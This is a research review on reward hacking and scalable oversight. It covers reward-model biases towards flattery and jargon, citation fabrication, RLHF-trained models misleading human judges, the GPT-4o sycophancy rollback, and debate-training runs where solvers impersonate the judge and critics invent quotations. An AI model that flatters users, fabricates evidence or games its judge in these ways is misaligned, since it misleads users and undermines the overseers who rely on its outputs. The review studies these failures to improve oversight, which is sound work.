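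Under weak pressure, training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, average scores can predict the wrong direction. Suppose a policy agrees with the user half the time. Every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the other scores 3. Corrections score far higher on average, and at β = 1 training cuts agreement from 50% to 30%. At the stronger pressure of β = 4, training raises agreement to 97% because the rare answers that score 3 become most of the policy's output.

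In this account, optimisation only amplifies a bias already present in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to labelers who favour answers that express agreement. In their experiments, the reward favoured agreement on a sizeable share of prompts, and this bias predicted the direction in which the policy's behaviour changed.

### What reward models prefer and what people prefer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on the same pairs of answers. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had an AI model write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. In one jargon pair, a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged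 each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

The four reward models tested differed from the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness the rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance. For list formatting it was only about 15%, mainly because people liked the lists too.

The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. Three general-purpose models used as AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these judges would add a bias towards flattery that the raters did not have.

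Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%, which seems too slight a preference to explain a strong one in the models.

Part of the explanation may be that a reward model compares two fixed scores, whereas people's votes vary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.18 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead would put the jargon version ahead in every pair where nothing else differed, so a weak tendency among annotators would become a rule, much as a majority vote turns a slight shared lean into a near-certain verdict. A reward model can therefore score jargon higher very often but only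 by a small margin, and how much harm this does depends on the optimisation pressure.

Most of the raters in this study were crowdworkers who spent a few minutes on each task. They recorded which answer they liked, so their preferences don't measure which answer was correct.

One partial remedy added training pairs in which an AI model had rewritten the worse answer to include a feature such as jargon, while the label still marked it as worse. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon but only 3 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far. This method works on features that a developer has already thought of.

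### References that nobody checks

Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, so a reward model trained on votes like theirs could learn to reward references of any kind. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) imitates such a judge with a small preference model that receives surface features of an answer's citations, such as their number, but not whether the cited works exist. The model preferred answers from the fully trained version of a language model to those from the untrained base version in 86% of pairs. Most of the base version's answers had no citations, so much of this result reflects a preference for some references over none.

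The trained models also invented far more references. Naboulsi asked 12 open models 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research. The models came from three families, each with a base version and three successive stages of training. On questions about real but little-known works, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from about 5% in the base versions to 57% at the last stage.

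Asking for sources made this worse. The trained models fabricated in 34% of answers across all the questions when given an ordinary prompt, and in 74% when the prompt asked for citations. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the rate was about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase.

The timing of the increase in fabrication is evidence against the idea that careless judges taught the models to fabricate. Most of the increase appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers before any preference labels are used. The odds of fabrication were about ten times those of the base version after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after preference training. A model might also invent a paper when asked for one simply because it has learned to follow instructions and knows no suitable paper. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking,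 in which a model earns a higher score without doing better at the intended task, is possible here but not proven. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes too.

Citations can also distort an AI judge's assessment of facts. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven language models on true and false claims, with and without a citation attached. Any citation, real or fabricated, made the models less accurate overall. Fabricated citations attached to true claims did the most harm, raising the rate at which models denied a correct fact by 3 to 22 percentage points. The journal's prestige made no difference. Perhaps some models recognised the citation as dubious and rejected the claim along with it. In training, such a judge could penalise a correct answer for a bad citation. This might discourage fabrication,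 but it would also train the policy to treat the fact as false.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test with real people whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. Earlier experiments had built misleading models on purpose, through prompts or rigged rewards. Wen and colleagues used an ordinary training method and had people judge the model's outputs from before and after training.

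They trained models on two tasks with known answers. One was QuALITY, the reading questions from most of the early debate experiments. The other was a set of hard programming problems. The rewards came from three sources:

1. For one QuALITY run, a reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
2. For a second QuALITY run, a reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question.
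3. For programming, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests available. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the answers about the texts and ten students judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. No judge knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

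| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

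Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. In the second, judges ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of judges got worse, so a few gullible people can't account for the results. The judges didn't reduce their effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

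The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the earlier model's, and its invented evidence was more believable. It made up statistics for a question about free access to academic journals, and a judge with the source text open agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Judges had only three minutes to search a text of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The trained model's programs were harder to read and tended to pass all the judges' tests while failing others. One passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program for the same problem.

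Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to resemble human checking, which makes the trained model's success at passing simple tests less surprising. The two-test reward is still a fair imitation of RLHF, since it agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). When they trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead people.

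The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and judges with more time might have done better. Later training experiments also found that approval can rise without correctness rising, but most of them used AI judges.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors without a judge, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model. Naboulsi later had a similar failure with a probe trained on general true and false statements. A probe trained on citations did much better, ranking a fabricated citation above a real one 89% of the time. That result comes from one small model, and training such a probe requires someone to check thousands of citations first.

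### The GPT-4o rollback

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when users' ratings carry more weight in training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users found the model flattering and eager to agree. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

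In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

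Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery when they rate single answers, they are likely to reward it again when they compare two models. The experts noticed something that did not show up in the ratings, perhaps because they spent longer with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave.

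The case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. The failure also differs from accepting a false citation, since a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply may be accurately reporting that they enjoyed it.

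### Debate training with a weaker AI judge

Debate is supposed to make a judge harder to exploit, but the experiments with human judges used debaters that had not been trained against those judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early success with training, in which training debaters on QuALITY questions made an AI judge more accurate. However, the researchers assigned the debaters' sides, so the experiment could not show whether debate training leads a model to give better answers itself.

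Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both sides:

1. As the solver, it writes a solution to a problem.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution and writes a short critique.
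3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides eight times over whether the final answer is correct. Its weights never change.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. Six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The researchers compared this with training the solver alone, using the same judge, and with training on the true answers. They measured accuracy against the true answers in all three cases but used them to set rewards only in the last.

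| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or 45%. That percentage is a ratio of two small differences and depends on a single run with true answers.

The results after the peak matter more, because developers who have no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training in time. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

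Some of the delay could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver's first answers, so at any given step the solver had faced less pressure to exploit the judge. Slower training less obviously explains the higher peak.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge failed to track who was speaking and treated the solver's text as though it came from someone with no stake in the verdict.

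Two other methods did worse than the plain baseline. In one, the solver wrote its solution in short numbered steps. In the other, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, which is how people usually produce preference labels. The policy exploited that judge faster, though this test was only preliminary.

### Critics that learn to win without being right

The same incentives apply to the critic, which gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write much longer replies and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. This restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to judge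 hacking by default.

Telling the critic to be honest had little effect. The standard prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did by the end. Instead, it either pointed out steps the solver had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem. A prompt that told the critic to argue against every solution produced the same behaviour, because the reward was the same.

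In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. The judge could have caught an invented quotation by checking the solution or the problem, both of which it had been given, and this is much less work than opening a cited paper.

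When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge with a critique alone. The solver learned to use capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, but letting it respond still seems to have helped. The detective-story experiment could not test this effect because its rebuttals were fixed.

Training a critic to convince the judge of the truth was also hard. When the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them. This is a problem for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie,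 which assumes that the judge will respond to a refutation.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar 2026 project by Wells and colleagues, who also trained solvers and critics on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In that project, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and exploitation of the judge got worse as training went on. Both trends can occur together because a judge that rejects many correct solutions may reject wrong ones even more often, so the solver still gains by being right. That might be acceptable to a developer who wants only the solver's answers, but not to one who relies on the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to trust.

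Several differences could explain the contrast. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells's team limited the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, and adjusted all the policy's parameters. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues summarise, imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the best. They found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the solver did no better with a critic that did not learn alongside it than with no critic. If a fixed critic were enough, developers could avoid training a system to win arguments before a fallible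 judge.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Judge hacking may get worse as the policy becomes more capable relative to its judge, or it may depend mostly on the judge's own quality, whatever the policy can do. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) tried to separate these explanations. It paired two small policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with AI judges of various sizes, for 12 combinations. The policies solved school mathematics problems, and the judges saw each solution but no answer key.

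The share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. In one, it rose from 57% to 91%. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, and under weaker judges it fell, in one case from 33% to 2%. When Wang used the true answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the AI judges caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with true answers, so its results are weaker evidence about the judges.

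Many of the errors were simple. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and it convinced the strongest judge. The judge could have caught the error by checking the final addition, without looking up a source or knowing who was speaking.

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training were less deeply fooled by the end of it (a rank correlation of −0.69). Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. Size alone did not reliably predict how deeply a judge was fooled, since judges with seven or eight billion parameters from different developers varied widely.

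Wang tested whether a judge with a larger lead over the policy resists wrong answers for longer. After about 26 training steps, a three-billion-parameter judge with a large lead over the smaller policy accepted half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. A better judge with a smaller lead over the larger policy took about 90 steps to reach that point. In a second planned comparison, the judge with the smaller lead also took longer.

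This is only some evidence that the judge's own quality matters more than the gap between judge and policy. With only 12 combinations of judge and policy, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one combination, whereas scalable oversight is mainly concerned with judges weaker than the system they supervise. The exception showed no sign that the gap mattered, but its judge came from a different model family, which complicates the comparison. If the judge's quality does matter most, improving a judge's ability to check answers would be worthwhile even as policies grow more capable.

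### Which runs used people

| Training run | Source of the reward | Who or what assessed the results |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, QuALITY | Reward models trained on human votes or verdicts | People, compared with known answers |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two simple tests chosen to imitate human checks | People, compared with a full set of tests |
| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including users' ratings | Users, expert testers and automated evaluations |
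| Kenton and colleagues | AI judge | Known answers |
| Wells and colleagues | AI judge | Known answers |
| Wang | AI judge | Known answers |

No people judged the debates in these runs, so the evidence that debate training slows judge hacking comes entirely from AI judges. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, and that people supervising a much stronger AI system might fail in other ways. A person would probably dismiss a solution that announces that the judge is convinced. But people might do no better than the AI judge against a long critique or an invented quotation, since they found a large volume of claims persuasive in conversation.

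Wen and colleagues' results show that a policy can learn to mislead people without being trained directly on those people's verdicts. Wen and colleagues trained their policies only against reward models and simple tests, yet the people who later judged the outputs accepted more of the wrong ones. A policy that learns to exploit an automated judge's weaknesses can therefore also mislead people who share them.

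## Tests of ways to help judges check claims

A policy can only exploit what its judges fail to check, so researchers have looked for ways to make checking easier. Lessons in lateral reading do this by training the judges. Most methods for checking AI outputs instead change what the judges see or have another AI system do part of the checking.

### Evidence beside the answer

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and copy passages from the pages it found. Labelers compared pairs of its answers, each shown with the passages it cited. They mainly had to decide whether the passages backed the answer, which is easier than researching an unfamiliar subject and leaves less room for disagreement.

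People preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by humans using the same browser. That figure measures preference, so it doesn't show whether the passages made labelers more accurate. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references give a one-sided picture of the evidence. They also thought citations made the answers look more authoritative. One answer, based on an unreliable page, included the claim that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

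*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that put a short quotation next to each answer. Software ensured that the quotation matched its source word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that all of it was true. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system could decline the 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

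One comparison condition suggests that GopherCite's raters read the quotations. Menick and colleagues attached a random sentence from the relevant Wikipedia article to correct answers, and only 3.5% of these passed. Search Arena's voters, by contrast, rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. GopherCite's raters saw the quotation and were asked directly about it, whereas Search Arena's voters had to open a link without being asked to. A random sentence is also much easier to reject than a passage that sounds relevant.

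A claim can have a supporting quotation and still be false. GopherCite was no more truthful than earlier models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It quoted from whatever pages the search engine returned, and those pages could be wrong or describe a fictional world. A judge who checks only the quotation therefore can't tell whether the source is reliable.

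### Automatic citation checks

A research report by a current AI system may draw on hundreds of web pages, far more than a rater can read, so developers have automated the work of comparing claims with their cited sources. A typical checker splits the report into claims, downloads the page cited for each one, and uses a language model to check whether the page supports the claim.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who tested seven models and found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

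*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separately measures whether a citation's link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it backs the claim. When AI research agents searched more deeply, the factual accuracy of their cited claims fell, but the first two measures stayed about the same. A judge who checked only that the links opened and the pages looked relevant would have missed the decline.

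The checkers also miss some errors. SemanticCite, which compares citations with the full text of their sources, reaches a weighted accuracy of 84%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that such checks fail silently when a model has invented the web address, because there is no page to read. Many checkers also skip sentences without a citation, so a policy trained against them could escape a penalty by leaving its doubtful claims uncited. *DEER* (2025) handles some of these sentences by tracing them back to the earlier sentences they depend on and using those sentences' citations.

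Current models can be surprisingly bad at even the simplest check, whether a reference is genuine. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models web search and asked them to classify 100 references as valid or invalid, with 50 of each. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model scored 56%, rejecting all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

### How fake references affect AI judges

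An AI judge may be swayed by a reference even if nobody has asked it to check one. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes an early test of this, in which a language model invented a book, with an author, year and page number, to support an answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tested real references and found that adding a list of them to the end of an answer did not make a GPT-4o-mini judge favor it. The judge often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score.

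But a citation attached to a specific claim may work differently from a crude list at the end of an answer. Among the seven models in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, a citation for a false claim made the Llama, Claude and GPT models less likely to accept it, but made the Gemma and Phi-4 models more likely to. Claims about law were resistant in every model. Larger or more capable models were not consistently harder to mislead about true claims, so a developer would need to test the particular judge.

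Access to the right material helps a great deal, but doesn't remove all errors. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges and gave each the reference answer to every question. Checking against a reference answer is easier than checking against a source, which only contains evidence for the answer. The best judge was still wrong about one time in ten. The leading judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on one test of common sense.

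Adding judges hardly helped. Taking a majority vote among the top models raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, which suggests that the models tended to make the same mistakes. Having the judges criticise each other's verdicts and try again lowered accuracy in every configuration that Laddha and colleagues tested.

### When a few checks are worse than none

Checking takes time, so a judge can check only some of a debater's claims. A small experiment from 2026 rationed these checks for AI judges. It used debates about three invented worlds, each described in a page of text that only the debaters could read. Two copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters debated each of 106 questions three times. Before deciding, the judge could ask another model whether the text supported a particular statement. That model could answer yes, no or not addressed.

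| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, 70-billion-parameter judge | Dishonest debater's wins, 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

The larger judge was fooled more than four times as often with one or two checks as with none. The debates that went wrong only after a check did so for two main reasons.

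In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the check wrongly discredited the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the correct answer was "not addressed". The checking model answered "no", and the judge counted this against a debater who was essentially right.

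About 80% of the smaller judge's cases went wrong in another way. The judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got confirmation that it was true, and took this as a sign that the debater's whole argument was sound. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers were in a similar position when they confirmed a Lojban phrase that appeared in both translations.

Better checking software could fix the first fault, but before looking up a statement, the judge would still have to ask what it would prove if it were true.

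The perfect score with 20 checks is encouraging, but it comes from only 39 debates. Even if the dishonest debater's real chance of winning were still 5.3%, it would lose all 39 about one time in eight. The judge also did very well with no checks, so checks had more room to lower its accuracy than to raise it. People judging debates without documents have done far worse, so a few checks might help them more.

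### Critics whose objections the judge can test

A critic can save the judge from choosing what to check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then decided for itself whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

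The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last column shows how often the judge had worked something out for itself instead of repeating what it had read, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
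|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked less once they had a critic. Because both problems occurred in the same pairings, the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

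*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case where the critic helped. The task was to write a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram, with n points and a given total s, the sum of the sizes of all its branches. The program assumed this was possible whenever s was at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that would fail, with three points and a total of three. The judge worked out that three points need a total of at least five, and rejected the program.

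In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of tests that looked thorough, but the entry for zero relied on a special rule that was not in the code. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence. The judge had access to the code, so missing sources did not cause the mistake.

In the three pairings where critics helped, they mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, lowering the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. False acceptance is the more harmful error in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. A second round of argument added almost nothing, as judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit from one critique. That may not hold during training, when a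 critic can learn to make false accusations. Kenton and colleagues' solver benefited from a chance to reply when the judge was weak.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the largest Qwen model fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The judges were AI models, and each problem contained everything they needed to test an objection. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented some flaws. The researchers recommend that developers first try a small set of questions with known answers, to see whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge tests what the critic says.

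### Ratings after the consequences are known

Judges would have less need to check advice if they could see how it turned out. In ordinary RLHF, a rater scores advice before anyone has acted on it, so the score depends on what the rater expects to happen, and persuasive advice can raise those expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that shows the rater a simulated outcome before they score the advice.

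In the main example, a shopping chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three televisions. The customer wants 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications.

1. The customer questions the chatbot.
2. The customer buys a television or leaves without one.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K.
4. The rater compares two such episodes, knowing how each one ended.

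The chatbot's sales talk doesn't affect the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. A language model played both the customer and the rater to produce the training labels. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

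| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from people returning their purchase | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. By this measure, customers of the first chatbot would have done better on average to buy nothing. Yet until they found out what they had bought, they rated it as highly as the other chatbot's customers rated theirs. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions.

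This is strong evidence that early ratings can miss bad advice, and people confirmed the result even though an AI judge had supplied the training labels. But the shop is an easy case, because the outcome comes quickly and is easy to check against the specifications. A realistic simulation of the aspirin advice would nearly always end with the child recovering, since Reye's syndrome is rare, and a rater who saw that ending might rate the advice higher. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions whose effects unfold over many stages.

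### Rubrics, hidden test questions and bonuses

A rubric lists the criteria by which a rater should judge an answer. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators each judged 100 pairs of answers. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by the AI model Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. A poor rubric can evidently cause a competent judge to choose the wrong answer. The comparison had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much the human-written rubrics helped.

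*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A project that measured only consistency would have recorded this as progress. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), adding typical examples and context to an AI judge's rubric brought its scores closer to people's, while more complex criteria tended to reduce agreement. The same paper cites 2017 research on human raters, in which concrete examples and advice on which tools to use improved accuracy for people who lacked knowledge of the task.

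Labelling projects often include hidden questions with known answers to check who is paying attention. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 annotators each judged nine pairs of answers, two of which were hidden tests, and earned a bonus if they got both right. Those who passed were also more accurate on the other seven, which helps a project decide whose labels to keep. But every annotator could earn the bonus, so the result doesn't show that money made anyone more careful. The bonus in Recchia and colleagues' study had no clear effect. Hidden tests also require questions that the developer can already answer, and there are few of these where scalable oversight matters most.

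Hiring experts as judges may help more than either method, but there is little direct evidence. The researchers who judged answers in SciArena penalised bad citations, while the members of the public who judged them in Search Arena did not, but the tasks and answer formats also differed.

### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

AI judges already do better than paid raters on some kinds of checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, along with careful reference labels. They built an AI rater that searched the web for evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

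| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI rater's evidence | 91.3% |

People took over the 280 sentences on which the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority answer among people was right on 71.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new material would probably be a little smaller.

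Jain and colleagues also varied what people saw before judging those sentences. Showing only the search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI rater's own verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, the change from 61.5% to 64.0% was not significant. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, despite repeated warnings that the material could be misleading.

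The researchers also tested a short debate, with one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. Both arguments came with evidence, but the debate neither helped nor hurt compared with giving people nothing. People may have ignored it.

The people who reached 91.3% had had more practice than those who reached 89.3%, so the evidence may not account for the whole difference. In a later round, raters from the same pool scored 82.7% individually with no help, up from 75.1% at first. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI rater's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore need to be replaced as raters improve.

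Shi and colleagues later tested human-AI teams on a wider range of tasks. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets, including factual questions, signs of deception and dangerous plans by AI agents. Panels of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew whether to trust the panel or Sonnet would have scored 78.0%.

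People and AI models make many of the same errors, but two AI models have even more errors in common. The correlation in errors was about 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A person is therefore a more independent check on a model than a second model is, provided the person hasn't seen the first model's answer.

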